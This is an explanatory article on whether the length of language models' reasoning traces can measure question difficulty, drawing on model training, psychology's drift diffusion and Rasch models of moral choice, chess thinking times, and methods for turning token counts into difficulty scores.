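# Reasoning time as a measure of difficulty in language models

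## What reasoning time is and what it might measure

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate text before its final answer. This text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, is a few lines long for some questions and many pages long for others. Researchers call its length reasoning time, by analogy with the time a person spends thinking, and several have asked whether it shows how difficult a question is.

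If reasoning time measures difficulty, someone should be able to sort easy questions from hard ones using only the lengths of a model's reasoning traces. Google's documentation for developers lists "Where was DeepMind founded?" among easy tasks. Among hard ones, it lists a problem from a 2025 American school mathematics contest, which asks for the sum of all whole-number bases *b* above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. Moral questions also vary in difficulty. Most people would find it easy to say whether a nurse may take cash from a sleeping patient's wallet to pay for her lunch. They would find it hard to say whether a son should break his promise never to put his father in a care home, now that the son has lost his job because of nursing him. Anyone can sort these four questions by reading them, but the measure would have to sort them, and ten thousand others,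 by trace length alone. If it can, Davidson (2026) suggests in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* that long reasoning could flag cases that a human should look at again, in content moderation and perhaps in medicine, law or hiring.

### Tokens and traces

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes each new token from all the text before it. A reasoning trace therefore gives the model more rounds of computation before the answer, and somewhere to keep intermediate results. In the number puzzle, 97 in base *b* means 9*b* + 7 and 17 means *b* + 7. Since 9*b* + 7 equals 9(*b* + 7) − 56, the second number divides the first only if *b* + 7 divides 56. Because *b* is above 9, *b* + 7 must be 28 or 56, so *b* is 21 or 49, and the sum is 70. A reasoning trace lets the model write down and check these steps instead of producing "70"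 immediately. The DeepMind question, whose answer is London, doesn't require such steps.

The tokens in the trace are called reasoning tokens. The number of reasoning tokens for one answer is the trace length, the usual proxy for reasoning time. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. The trace is not a transcript of the computation inside the model. In MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, Andrea Gregor de Varda, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out that traces often contain errors and nonsense even when the final answer is right.

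### How training produces long traces

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek described a training method that produces long traces without asking for them. Its first model, R1-Zero, practised on mathematics, programming and logic problems with checkable answers. For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts. A program marked them, comparing a mathematical result with the known one or running code against test cases, and gave credit for a correct answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required markers. The training procedure then scored each attempt against the other 15:

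*A* = (*r* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

where *r* is the attempt's own reward. Suppose that 4 attempts out of 16 are right and earn 1, that the others earn 0, and that all 16 have the format right. The mean is 0.25, the right attempts score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes the text of the positive attempts more likely and that of the negative ones less likely.

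The scoring doesn't directly depend on length. But if attempts that try a second method or recheck a sum are right more often, they get positive scores more often, and the model learns to write more like them. When all 16 attempts at a problem are right, every reward equals the mean, so the problem has no effect on what the model learns. R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer over training, while its accuracy on the 2024 edition of AIME, the contest the number puzzle comes from, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

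The engineers still influence length indirectly. DeepSeek capped each attempt at 32,768 tokens and later raised the cap to 65,536, and both trace length and accuracy jumped. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the method, the cap matters because an attempt that hits it before reaching an answer gets no reward, even if the reasoning was sound. One team in the survey set a cap of 24,000 tokens and saw responses settle at about 9,000, while another set 16,000 and saw about 5,000. The task also matters. *Rank-R1* (2025) used similar training to teach models to rank documents and found no noticeable growth in length, perhaps because ranking is simpler or because the models had already learned to follow instructions.

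Some developers reward or penalise length directly. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) tried rewarding length for its own sake, and responses grew longer but performance got worse. Others penalise length to get more out of each token, an approach that *DLER* (2025) tries to improve. Two models may differ in trace length because their developers had different views about cost, so it is safer to compare trace lengths across questions within one model than across models on the same question.

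Nobody can write a program that marks the son's decision about his father right or wrong, so this part of the training contains no moral dilemmas like his. DeepSeek also trained the released version of R1 on example traces and on general requests, using models of human preference to score the answers. A reasoning model still handles a moral dilemma largely with habits formed on mathematics and code, and Davidson leaves open whether those habits carry over.

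### Why tokens and not seconds

People's thinking time is measured in seconds, but MIT News reports that the seconds a model takes depend more on the computer hardware than on the effort the model puts into the problem. They also depend on how many other customers the server is handling, so the same question sent to the same model may take twice as long on a busy afternoon with no change in the trace. On a single undisturbed machine, seconds and tokens would give nearly the same measure. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) describes response time as almost proportional to the number of tokens, with some extra slowing as the text gets longer.

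Raw token counts are also a poor way to compare models from different companies. In *FinRetrieval* (2026), a test of looking up financial data, all the models with reasoning switched on took between 25 and 45 seconds per query, but the median token counts were about 75,000 for Anthropic's Claude, 28,000 for OpenAI's models and 9,000 for Google's. *FinRetrieval* attributes this gap to differences in how the companies report thinking tokens.

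### What developers show, and what users can set

DeepSeek returns the reasoning trace, according to its *Thinking Mode*, so users can read it and measure its length. OpenAI and Google withhold the raw text but provide a summary on request and report the number of reasoning tokens. In an example from OpenAI's guide, 1,024 of a response's 1,186 output tokens were reasoning. The reported counts may be coarse, because Davidson notes that those for o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, come in multiples of 64.

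Anthropic shows the least of its models' reasoning. According to *Thinking*, its current documentation, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Users get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on the newer models. Anthropic still charges for the full reasoning, so the billed token count reflects the length of the real trace. A word count of the summary would only measure how much the summarising model wrote.

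When reasoning tokens aren't counted separately, some researchers use the length of the whole output instead, as *Thinking with Reasoning Skills* (2026) does. This often introduces little error. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of generated text across its runs. The share is lower at low effort and on tasks with long answers. Moral questions can easily produce long answers if the model has to justify its verdict, and the count then includes the justification.

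Most developers also offer an effort setting, which lets the user make the model reason more or less. OpenAI's guide lists levels from "none" to "xhigh", Google's run from "minimal" to "high", and Anthropic's from "low" to "max". *Exstill* (2026) cites DeepSeek's figures for its V4.1-Flash model, which show that raising the effort from 25 to 100 lengthens an answer to a 2026 AIME problem from 4,600 tokens to 11,400. Trace length can reflect the question only if the researcher holds this setting fixed.

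Reasoning length varies even when the setting is fixed. According to OpenAI's guide, its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks and more on complex ones, and Google describes an automatic adjustment to the complexity of the request. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* adds that a simple factual question may get no reasoning at all, so its trace length is zero. The companies wrote these descriptions for customers, to explain what the products should do. It takes an experiment to find out whether the adjustment follows difficulty, and in what sense of difficulty.

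### Where the idea comes from

Psychologists have long used response time, the time a person takes to answer, as evidence about what happens before the answer. Davidson mentions that it has been used to study how readily an attitude comes to mind and to detect implicit associations. He also mentions a consistent finding that people slow down when choices are more complex and there is more information to consider. Response time is a noisy measure because it includes seeing the item, reading it, paying attention and moving a hand to click, as well as any deliberation. People also differ in how quickly they go through surveys. Averaging over many people and items removes some of the noise.

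The corresponding observation about language models dates from December 2024. For *HARP*, Yue, Madaan and colleagues (2024) collected 5,409 problems from American mathematics contests and sorted them into six levels of difficulty, using expert ratings of the contests. They tested ten models on the 4,780 problems whose short answers a program could check. Every model wrote more on the harder problems. This was perhaps to be expected of the o1 models, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length, but it was also true of models that presumably had no such training. Yue and colleagues compared this to the way chess players spend longer on difficult positions.

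They also recognized that models might be imitating their training text. Human-written solutions to the same problems also get longer with difficulty, so a model could have learned how long the answer to a hard-looking problem usually is and write that much whether or not the extra text helps. This doubt has persisted. De Varda and colleagues later compared trace lengths with human response times on problems with right answers, in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. Davidson did the same for choices between offensive social media posts, where no answer is correct.

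### Five meanings of "hard"

In all of this work, "difficulty" can mean at least five things: people take a long time to answer the question, the model often gets it wrong, it needs many steps, the options are closely balanced, or informed people disagree about it. Several of these may be true of the son's promise to his father, so they are easy to confuse. But each can occur without some of the others.

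People can be slow because there is a lot to read. A two-page account of a parking dispute with an obvious culprit takes a while to judge, but only because of its length. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a correlation of *r* = 0.669 between item length and response time, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and had to remove the effect of length before comparing people with models.

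A model's error rate also may not match how hard a problem is for people. On HARP, nearly all the models did worse as the levels rose, but Meta's Llama models improved slightly on the problems that were hardest for human contestants. Their answers there often switched to the correct result with no justification, and Yue and colleagues suspect that the problems had been in the training data. A model can also have a high error rate on questions that require no reasoning. Asked for an obscure fact, such as who was mayor of some small village in 1931, it may be wrong nearly every time.

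Adding up the first fifty prime numbers is hard only in the sense that it takes many steps, 49 additions in all. A careful model will get it right, no other answer is a close competitor, and nobody disputes that the total is 5,117. Training on checkable answers ties trace length most directly to this kind of difficulty, because the extra text helps the model get a long calculation right.

Choosing between closely balanced options need not take long. Suppose two strangers are drowning, equally near, and a bystander has one rope. The reasons for throwing it to either are exactly equal, so the call is as close as it could be, but the bystander has nothing to work out, and almost everyone agrees that saving either one is right. People can also disagree about a question without any of them finding the options balanced. Asked whether it is wrong to eat meat, a committed vegetarian and a cattle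 farmer may each answer within a second and with complete confidence, so neither one's response time would reveal that they disagree.

Error rate, one of the five, is usually unavailable for moral questions because it requires an answer key. There is none for the son's promise. The nurse's theft comes closer to having one, since hardly anybody would defend her, but a key made only of cases like hers would contain no hard items. A researcher can instead score the model against the majority's verdict, but on a divided question that measures how far the model departs from most people, who may be mistaken. Researchers therefore mostly can't test whether the model goes wrong on moral questions where it writes the most, which is the most direct check available in mathematics. The evidence for moral judgement has to come from how long people take, how evenly an experimenter has balanced the options,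 or how far opinion divides.

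## Why a harder judgement should take longer

Most people would expect a difficult decision to take longer than an easy one, but we need a mechanism to tell when that expectation should fail. Psychologists have a mechanism for human choices that is precise enough to calculate with. It predicts that people will decide slowly when the reasons for the options are nearly balanced, and that a clear case can take just as long if the person is being careful.

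### The drift diffusion model

Suppose someone has to say whether a picture contains more white pixels or more black ones. According to the drift diffusion model, she keeps a running total of the evidence. The total starts at zero, rises when what she sees favours white and falls when it favours black. If there are more white pixels, the total climbs at an average rate *v*, called the drift, while random noise of size *s* pushes it up and down. She answers "white" when the total reaches a boundary at +*a*. If the noise carries it to −*a* first, she answers "black" and is wrong. The drift reflects how clearly the evidence favours one option, and the boundary reflects how much evidence she wants before answering.

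Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, give formulas from which the average time and the error rate follow:

mean decision time = (*a*/*v*) · tanh(*av*/*s*²)

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2*av*/*s*²))

Tanh is close to its input when the input is small, and levels off at 1 when the input is large. With a strong drift, the mean time is therefore roughly *a*/*v*, which is distance divided by speed. As the drift shrinks to zero, the mean time approaches *a*²/*s*², because only noise moves the total to a boundary.

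In a moral judgement, the two boundaries stand for two verdicts, and an "error" is a verdict against the side that the person's own reasons favour overall. The nurse who takes cash from a sleeping patient would produce a strong drift towards "wrong". The son who promised to keep his father out of a care home would produce a weak drift one way or the other. With *s* set to 1, the formulas give these results:

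| | Boundary *a* | Drift *v* | Mean time | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear case | 1 | 2 | 0.48 | 1.8% |
| Close call | 1 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 38% |
| Clear case, more caution | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.03% |
| Close call, more caution | 2 | 0.25 | 3.70 | 27% |

The close call takes twice as long as the clear case. But someone who wants twice as much evidence before deciding takes 1.00 units on the clear case, slightly longer than the less cautious person takes on the close call. A researcher who saw only those two times would think the two judgements were equally hard, because the times don't show how much evidence each person wanted.

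The error rates do separate the torn person from the careful one. Moral questions rarely have an answer key, but if a person could forget her earlier answers, the researcher could give her the same case many times and count how often she chose her less favoured verdict. The torn person would choose it 38 times in 100, and the careful one almost never. This is impractical with people, but a language model can easily answer the same question a hundred times with no memory of its previous attempts.

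Individual times also vary widely. Srivastava and colleagues' formula for the spread gives a standard deviation of 0.32 around a mean of 0.48 for the clear case, and 0.80 around 0.98 for the close call. Many clear cases will therefore take longer than many close calls, so only averages are informative.

People may also lean towards one verdict before they consider the case. The model represents this by starting the total away from zero. If the reasons balance exactly and the boundary is 1, starting halfway towards one verdict cuts the average time from 1 to 0.75, even though the reasons are no clearer.

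### Close for one person, clear for another

Psychologists had noticed that people who say they would push a man onto a track to stop a trolley heading for five others usually take longer to answer than people who say they would not. Joshua Greene explained this by saying that simple moral rules come to mind first, and people have to override them by reflection before they can choose the better outcome. In *Use of a Rasch model to predict response times to utilitarian moral dilemmas*, Baron, Gürçay and colleagues (2012) considered an alternative, in which the two answers compete from the start and people are slow when they are about equally drawn to both.

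To find where it is even, they borrowed the Rasch model from educational testing. It gives each person an "ability" *A*, here the tendency to choose the answer with the better consequences, and each dilemma a "difficulty" *D*, its tendency to put people off that answer. The labels are arbitrary, and swapping the two answers would work just as well. The chance that the person chooses the answer with the better consequences is

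1 / (1 + exp(−(*A* − *D*)))

If *A* and *D* are both 1, the chance is 50%. If the same person faces a dilemma with a *D* of −1, the chance rises to 88%.

Baron and colleagues applied this to five existing data sets. Response times were longest when a person's "ability" matched the dilemma's "difficulty". At that point the person was indifferent between the two answers, and both took equally long. People with low "ability" took longer on the "easier" dilemmas because those were the ones on which they were closest to indifferent.

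Baron and Gürçay extended the analysis to 24 studies in *Meta-analysis of response-time tests of the sequential two-systems model of moral judgment*. Some studies used gruesome, far-fetched cases like the trolley problem, some used more realistic trade-offs, and others set a good outcome against a rule such as not lying under oath. Greene's account predicts that people will still take longer to give the answer with the better consequences when they are equally likely to give either answer, but on average there was no difference in response time.

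The researchers did find that people who chose that answer more often were slower whichever answer they gave. The effect came entirely from differences between people, not between dilemmas. Their simulation best reproduced the pattern when it gave these people wider boundaries as well as a different drift, so the researchers interpreted the extra time as caution. If some people are habitually more cautious than others, a slow person may not be finding the questions any harder.

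The Rasch analysis also complicates the idea that a dilemma has a difficulty of its own. A dilemma that splits a group evenly may be a close call for everyone in it, or it may seem obvious to each side, like the question about eating meat. A researcher can't tell these cases apart by comparing a model's trace lengths with how evenly opinion is divided. Average response times would help, as long as the groups she compares are about equally cautious.

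### Response times on the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks whether it should stay on course or swerve. Either choice kills someone. The possible victims vary in number, age, sex, fitness, social status and species, and some are crossing against a red light. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) used the answers to estimate how much weight each respondent put on each feature. The net value of swerving, *U*, is the total weight of the characters saved by swerving minus the total weight of those saved by staying on course. The estimated chance that the respondent chooses to swerve is 1/(1 + exp(−*U*)), which is 50% when the two choices are worth the same to that person.

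Kim and colleagues then started with 22,451 judgements by 1,727 respondents in the United States and dropped those that took more than two minutes, because visitors could leave and come back. They compared the remaining response times with how far the estimated chance was from 50%. Responses took longer on average when the scenario was closer to an even choice for the respondent.

This result fits the drift diffusion model, and the sample is much larger than a typical laboratory study's. But Kim and colleagues plot the result without giving a coefficient, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation in response time is explained by closeness. They also don't mention adjusting for the number of characters in a scenario. If scenarios with more characters tend to be more evenly balanced, some of the effect comes from the time people take to look at the characters rather than to weigh the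 choice.

### Separating caution from difficulty

*Response time modelling reveals evidence for multiple, distinct sources of moral decision caution* (Andrejević, White and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments that changed people's caution without changing the judgement they had to make. Participants read that someone had received $10 and given part of it to another person. They had three seconds to call this very bad, bad, good or very good. In half of the 242 trials, they knew they would then learn how generous the recipient had been in an earlier round and judge the same gift again. They made the first judgement without that information, so the information could not make that judgement easier or harder.

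People still slowed down when they expected more information. The delay was 23 milliseconds in the first experiment, which mixed the two kinds of trial and kept 55 participants for analysis, and 138 milliseconds in the second, which presented the two kinds in separate blocks to another 57. Their verdicts did not detectably change. Andrejević and colleagues fitted a drift diffusion model to the data and found wider boundaries on the trials where people expected to learn more, with a probability of 91% in the first experiment and over 99% in the second. Like the cautious judge of the clear case, these participants took longer to reach the same verdict on the same gift.

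People also took longer to judge stingy gifts, by 26 to 28 milliseconds for each dollar less. Andrejević and colleagues traced this to two causes. The drift was weaker for stingy gifts than for generous ones, as if people took in bad news more slowly, and the starting point was nearer to "good", so people needed more evidence to condemn than to endorse. Response times alone could not have distinguished these causes from each other, or from the caution on the trials with more to come.

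The gift of $5 was an exception, because people judged it faster than $4 or $6. They called low gifts bad and high ones good, so an even split should have been close to the point of indifference and therefore slow to judge. The drift could not fully account for the faster judgements. Andrejević and colleagues suggest that an equal division is easy to recognise. If so, people had a ready-made rule for it and did not have to weigh anything.

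These results come from participants whom the researchers selected for sharing the norm that generosity is good and selfishness is bad. Andrejević and colleagues leave open whether they extend to traditional moral dilemmas, and say that the computations behind moral evidence are not yet well specified. With the pixels, it is clear what the evidence is and why looking longer supplies more of it. The son thinking about his promise has all the facts from the start, so whatever accumulates while he thinks must come from him, such as memories, imagined consequences or feelings about them.

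### Thinking for as long as it pays

People might also take longer over a question because they expect thinking to improve their answer. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested this on more than 12 million online games. For each position, they used the chess program Stockfish to find the best move according to a search one move deep and the best according to a search fifteen moves deep. The benefit of computation is the difference between the two moves' chances of winning, both estimated by the deep search. For example, if the move from the shallow search gives a player a 45% chance of winning and the move from the deep search gives 60%, the benefit is 0.15. The benefit is zero when both searches find the same move.

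At all eleven speeds of play, players spent longer on moves where the benefit was greater. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, average time per move grew by about 0.67 seconds in games with one minute per player, and by about 6.7 seconds in games with ten minutes. Stronger players adjusted their time to the benefit more than weaker ones, though the difference was modest.

Players can't know what a calculation will reveal until they make it, so Russek and colleagues also estimated the benefit players could expect, given uncertainty about how good each move was. This estimate predicted thinking time better. Players even slowed down when the obvious move was in fact the best, provided they had reason to doubt it, so thinking for longer can be sensible even when it doesn't change the choice.

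Uncertainty of this kind often accompanies a close call, but one can occur without the other. With the two drowning strangers and the single rope, the drift is zero, so the drift diffusion model gives the longest average decision time that its boundaries allow. But a bystander who thinks only as long as thinking is worth the time should throw the rope at once. The right amount of thought also depends on the stakes. A choice between two treatments for a dying patient deserves more thought than an equally close choice between two brands of biscuit, because a mistake about the treatments would do more harm.

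Russek and colleagues acknowledge work that disputes whether people weigh accuracy against time in this way. Their evidence also comes from chess, where a program can calculate how much a better move is worth, but nobody can calculate how much another hour of thought would improve the son's decision.

### The best length for a reasoning trace

If people think longer where it pays, perhaps training teaches language models to do the same. The proposed "Laws of Reasoning" expect a trace to grow with the complexity of the question, and Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, offer a reason why it should. They treat a task as a number of operations *T*, such as the additions in a long sum, which the model divides into *N* steps. Each step can go wrong in two ways. The model may pick the wrong thing to work out next, which is likelier when the whole task is large, or it may get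 the working wrong, which is likelier when the step contains a lot of it. In the simplest version of the theory,

accuracy = α · [(1 − *T*/*C*) · (1 − *T*/(*NM*))]*ᴺ*

where *M* is the model's capability, *C* is the largest task that its training prepared it for, and α is a constant. Adding steps makes each one easier, which raises the second factor. But every step is also another chance to go wrong, which is why the whole bracket is raised to the power *N*.

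With α = 1, *C* = 1,000, *M* = 20 and a task of 10 operations, the model is right about 50% of the time if it does everything in one step, 56% in four steps and 49% in twenty. Accuracy therefore peaks at an intermediate number of steps. Harder tasks need longer traces, so doubling the task to 20 operations raises the best length to six steps. More capable models need shorter traces, so if the model's capability doubles as well, the best length drops to three.

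Wu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, using the hardest level of a set of competition mathematics problems. They had each model write 60 solutions of varied length to each problem and noted which length, measured in reasoning steps rather than tokens, was right most often. The best length fell from 14 steps for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to 4 steps for the largest, with 72 billion. For the smallest model, they also measured each problem's difficulty as the share of the model's solutions that were wrong. Across 100 problems, the correlation between difficulty and best length was 0.57.

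That figure limits how closely we should expect trace length to track difficulty. Even if the small model had used the best length on every problem, the number of steps would have correlated with difficulty at only 0.57, accounting for about a third of the variation. The true relationship may be stronger, because 60 solutions spread over many lengths leave few at each, and on a problem the model rarely solves, one or two lucky successes decide which length counts as best.

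### Why models may miss the best length

The best length is the one at which solutions are most often correct, and a model may not write solutions of that length. In the Qwen2.5 results, the longest solutions were less accurate than those of the best length, by as much as 40 percentage points for the largest model.

Training is one reason for the mismatch, because the length of a model's reasoning can come partly from the examples it learned from. According to the published version of *When More Is Less* (2026), developers often use the same example traces to train different models on different tasks. A small model that learns from a large model's compact solutions may try to do too much in each step, while a large model that learns from a small model's solutions may take smaller steps than it needs to.

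Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward training that DeepSeek used, can correct this. Wu and colleagues trained a small model on sums with 24 additions, starting from a mixture of solution lengths. Five-step solutions were right 96% of the time, compared with 68% for 24-step solutions, and training shifted the model towards five-step solutions. In another experiment, a Qwen2.5 model's answers to programming problems got shorter as its accuracy rose. The answers of DeepSeek's R1-Zero got longer under a similar reward, which is compatible with the theory if R1-Zero's answers were too short at first and the Qwen2.5 model's were too long.

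But the correction depends on the reward. Wu and colleagues' proof assumes that the model tries several lengths and that the longer or shorter ones fail more often. When every attempt succeeds, as on a very easy question, the reward doesn't discourage the model from writing three pages when one line is enough. The model also has to settle on a length before it is clear how hard the question is, whereas Wu and colleagues could calculate the best length from 60 finished attempts.

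The theory defines the best trace length by accuracy, so a moral dilemma may not have one. Parts of the son's problem resemble a sum. He can work out what home care would cost, how long his savings would last and who else could help, and a model might need many steps to do this properly. Weighing the promise against the result is a different task, with no correct total. A long trace on his question could mean that there was a lot to work out, even if the final choice was easy.

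### Tokens and evidence

A reasoning trace only loosely resembles the running total in the drift diffusion model. If the resemblance were close, each token would be a small piece of evidence, and a long trace would mean that the reasons nearly cancelled out.

In the drift diffusion model, every moment of deliberation supplies evidence. But a reasoning trace can contain hundreds of tokens that restate the question, set out headings or repeat a point, without necessarily moving the language model towards either answer.

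The noise in the drift diffusion model is also independent from one moment to the next, so it tends to cancel out, and waiting for more evidence always lowers the error rate. In the table, moving the boundary from 1 to 2 cut errors on the clear case from 1.8% to 0.03%. But in a reasoning trace, a mistake near the start can spread through everything that follows, which is why extra steps eventually reduce accuracy in Wu and colleagues' theory.

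The two processes also stop for different reasons. The person in the drift diffusion model stops when the evidence reaches her boundary. A language model stops reasoning when it produces the token that ends the trace. It learned when to do this from its training examples, rewards and length caps. The effort setting resembles a boundary, but the model's caution may still vary between questions when the setting is fixed. A model trained to be careful about medicine or race might write more about any question that mentions them, even an easy one.

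A researcher could check how far the comparison holds by cutting a trace off at intervals, making the model answer immediately, and recording how often it gives each answer. If the trace works like a running total, the preference for one answer should grow gradually, more slowly on close calls, and the model should stop at about the same level of confidence each time. If the model already gives the same answer every time when cut off after the first line, the length of the rest of the trace measures something other than how hard it was to decide.

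## Turning token counts into a difficulty score

A raw token count depends on the difficulty of a question, but also on chance, the length of the question and the model's writing habits. Researchers usually try to remove these other influences by giving the model each question several times, averaging the logarithms of the token counts, and subtracting the part predicted by the length of the prompt. They then compare the result only with the same model's results on other questions.

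### Why average several traces

A language model normally chooses each token partly at random, so it may write 600 tokens on a question once and 900 the next time. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0, the model always takes the most likely token and writes nearly the same trace every time, but that one trace may be atypical.

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* tested this on items where people and models chose the better of two explanations for the events in a short story. At temperature 0, the models got stuck in loops on some items and produced very high token counts. Averaging 25 traces at the temperature the developers recommend raised the correlation between trace length and human response time from 0.41 to 0.55 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and from 0.23 to 0.32 for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.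 DeepSeek-R1's gain from averaging ten traces was smaller and could have been due to chance. The temperature also matters, since GPT-OSS-20B's correlation was only 0.22 even with 25 traces at a temperature of 2, which makes the text much more erratic.

The number of traces needed depends on how much they vary:

standard error = σ / √*k*

where σ is the standard deviation of the log trace lengths for one item and *k* is the number of traces. For GPT-OSS-20B, σ was 0.42 at the recommended temperature. It needed 18 traces to bring the standard error down to about 0.1, which means that the average length is typically off by about 10%. R1's traces varied less, and five were enough. At a temperature of 2, GPT-OSS-20B would have needed more than 268.

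### Why take logarithms

One runaway trace has much less influence on a difficulty score if we average the logarithms of the token counts instead of the counts themselves. Suppose a model considers the nurse who takes cash from a sleeping patient four times, writing 400, 500, 600 and 4,500 tokens. The last trace is long because the model keeps rechecking a point it has already settled. In four attempts at the case of the son's promise to his father, it writes 900, 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200 tokens. The ordinary averages are 1,500 for the nurse and 1,050 for the son, so the nurse's case looks harder. Averaging the logarithms and converting back to tokens gives about 860 for the nurse and 1,040 for the son, which makes the son's case look harder.

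Logarithms also turn ratios into differences. Doubling a trace's token count adds 0.69 to its natural logarithm, whether the trace grows from 200 tokens to 400 or from 5,000 to 10,000. This suits token use, which seems to grow by ratios as difficulty increases. In *GIM* (2026), a test whose tasks each combine several kinds of thinking, average token use rose roughly exponentially with a statistical estimate of each item's difficulty, so its logarithm rose by about the same amount with each equal step in difficulty. But *GIM* counted prompt tokens as well as those the model wrote, so some of the rise could come from harder items having longer prompts.

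### Why subtract the effect of prompt length

A long prompt gives the model more to restate and check, even if the question is easy. To allow for this, the researcher fits a line across all items that predicts the log of the trace length from the log of the prompt length. An item's score is how far the log of its trace length falls above or below the line.

Suppose the line predicts 600 reasoning tokens for a 100-token prompt and 1,200 for a 400-token prompt. The prompt about the son's promise is 100 tokens long, and the model writes 1,000 reasoning tokens in response. The prompt about a parking dispute is 400 tokens long, and the model writes 1,300. The parking dispute has the longer trace, but that trace is only 8% longer than predicted, while the trace for the son's promise is 67% longer than predicted. On the log scale, the parking dispute scores 0.08 and the son's promise scores 0.51.

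Subtracting the effect of prompt length can remove some of the real difficulty too. If someone adds to the son's story that his father has dementia and that his sister has offered to help, the prompt gets longer, and the added details may also make the choice harder. It is better to write items of about the same length, as Davidson did with his social media posts.

### Why stay within one model

Davidson reports that, given the same pairs of posts, OpenAI's o3 wrote 304 reasoning tokens on average and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 9B wrote 2,101. The models split text into tokens differently, and their training gave them different habits, so the gap doesn't mean the choices were seven times harder for Qwen.

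Putting all the models on a similar effort setting doesn't make their token counts much easier to compare. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found very uneven token use when models from different companies judged the same moral scenarios. Anthropic's setting in that experiment was a cap on tokens, while OpenAI and Google offered named levels, and nobody outside the companies knows which cap matches which level. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which uses a public collection of mathematical programming problems, does compare companies by token count. No other measure of effort was available for all of them, and the paper warns readers to treat those comparisons with caution.

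Researchers who pool several models can first convert each score into standard deviations above or below that model's own average. A model that writes seven times as much as the others on every problem then has no more influence on the pooled score than they do.

### What to do with failed attempts

If the items have an answer key, the researcher also has to decide whether to include incorrect attempts, which can make the score too high or too low.

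*Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to translate material on logic into a formal language. The median failed attempt used four to six times as many reasoning tokens as the median successful one. Some of that gap is presumably because the model failed on harder items. But if a model also writes more whenever it gets stuck, a few failures can dominate an item's average token count.

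*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) found that for some models, failed attempts got shorter as the problems got harder. DeepSeek V4 Pro's failed attempts averaged 79,100 tokens at the easiest of four difficulty levels and 54,800 at the hardest, while Claude Opus 4.6's averaged 101,700 and 73,900. The paper's simplest explanation is that the models give up on a line of reasoning sooner when the problem is very hard. A score that included these attempts would rate the hardest problems as easier than the moderately hard ones.

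When an attempt hits the token cap, its recorded length is only a minimum. The model might have needed another thousand tokens or another hundred thousand to finish.

### The shortest correct attempt

One solution is to use the length of the shortest successful attempt, which *ShorterBetter* (Yi, Wang and Li, 2025) calls the sample optimal length. The idea is that a model may repeat itself, recheck a result it already has or explore an alternative it doesn't need, so the shortest success is a better guide to how much reasoning the question requires.

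Yi and colleagues used this length to train two small reasoning models. Each model attempted every problem eight times. It received a reward for each correct answer, minus a penalty for every token by which the attempt's length differed from that of the shortest correct one. The models' outputs became 50% to 80% shorter with no overall loss of accuracy, which means that much of the original trace length can't have been necessary for getting the answer.

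The shortest correct attempt is also easily affected by luck. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses after one line will be right about half the time. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that the shortest sampled response was correct for over 60% of questions, so for most questions the score was simply the length of the shortest response. *SmartThinker* (2026) argues that the shortest correct response may be far from the typical correct one, and that pushing a model towards its length can reduce accuracy. It instead estimates the best length from the whole spread of correct and incorrect attempts.

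Suppose that two questions both produce traces of about 1,000 tokens, with the same spread as GPT-OSS-20B's, and that the log lengths follow a bell curve. The model gets one question right on all eight attempts and the other on two, and its successes are no shorter or longer than its failures. The shortest of the eight correct traces will typically be about 550 tokens long, and the shortest of the two about 790. The second question therefore seems to need over 40% more reasoning, although the model reasons for equally long on both. The score reflects the error rate, which is a different kind of difficulty. For the first question, the log of the shortest length is also about 1.7 times as noisy as the average of all eight log lengths.

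A related method measures difficulty within a single trace. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) cuts the trace after each step and finds the earliest cut at which the model can give the correct answer. If the model already has the answer at step 5 and writes 40 more steps, the difficulty is 5. The score doesn't depend on how long the model continues afterwards, but it is undefined if the model never reaches the correct answer.

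### Token complexity

Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, proposed looking for a threshold. They hypothesize that every question has a token complexity τ for a given model, and that the model answers correctly if and only if its response is at least τ tokens long.

To find τ, they gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other models 500 questions from each of three mathematics collections. They asked each question with 31 prompts, which produced responses of varied length. One prompt asked the model to think step by step, and another asked for only the final answer. Others asked it to use only numbers, abbreviate words, reply in Chinese or stay under a word limit. For each model and question, τ was the threshold that best separated the correct responses from the wrong ones. On one question, a threshold of about 53 tokens correctly classified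 29 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 31 responses. If the model never solved the question, τ was infinite.

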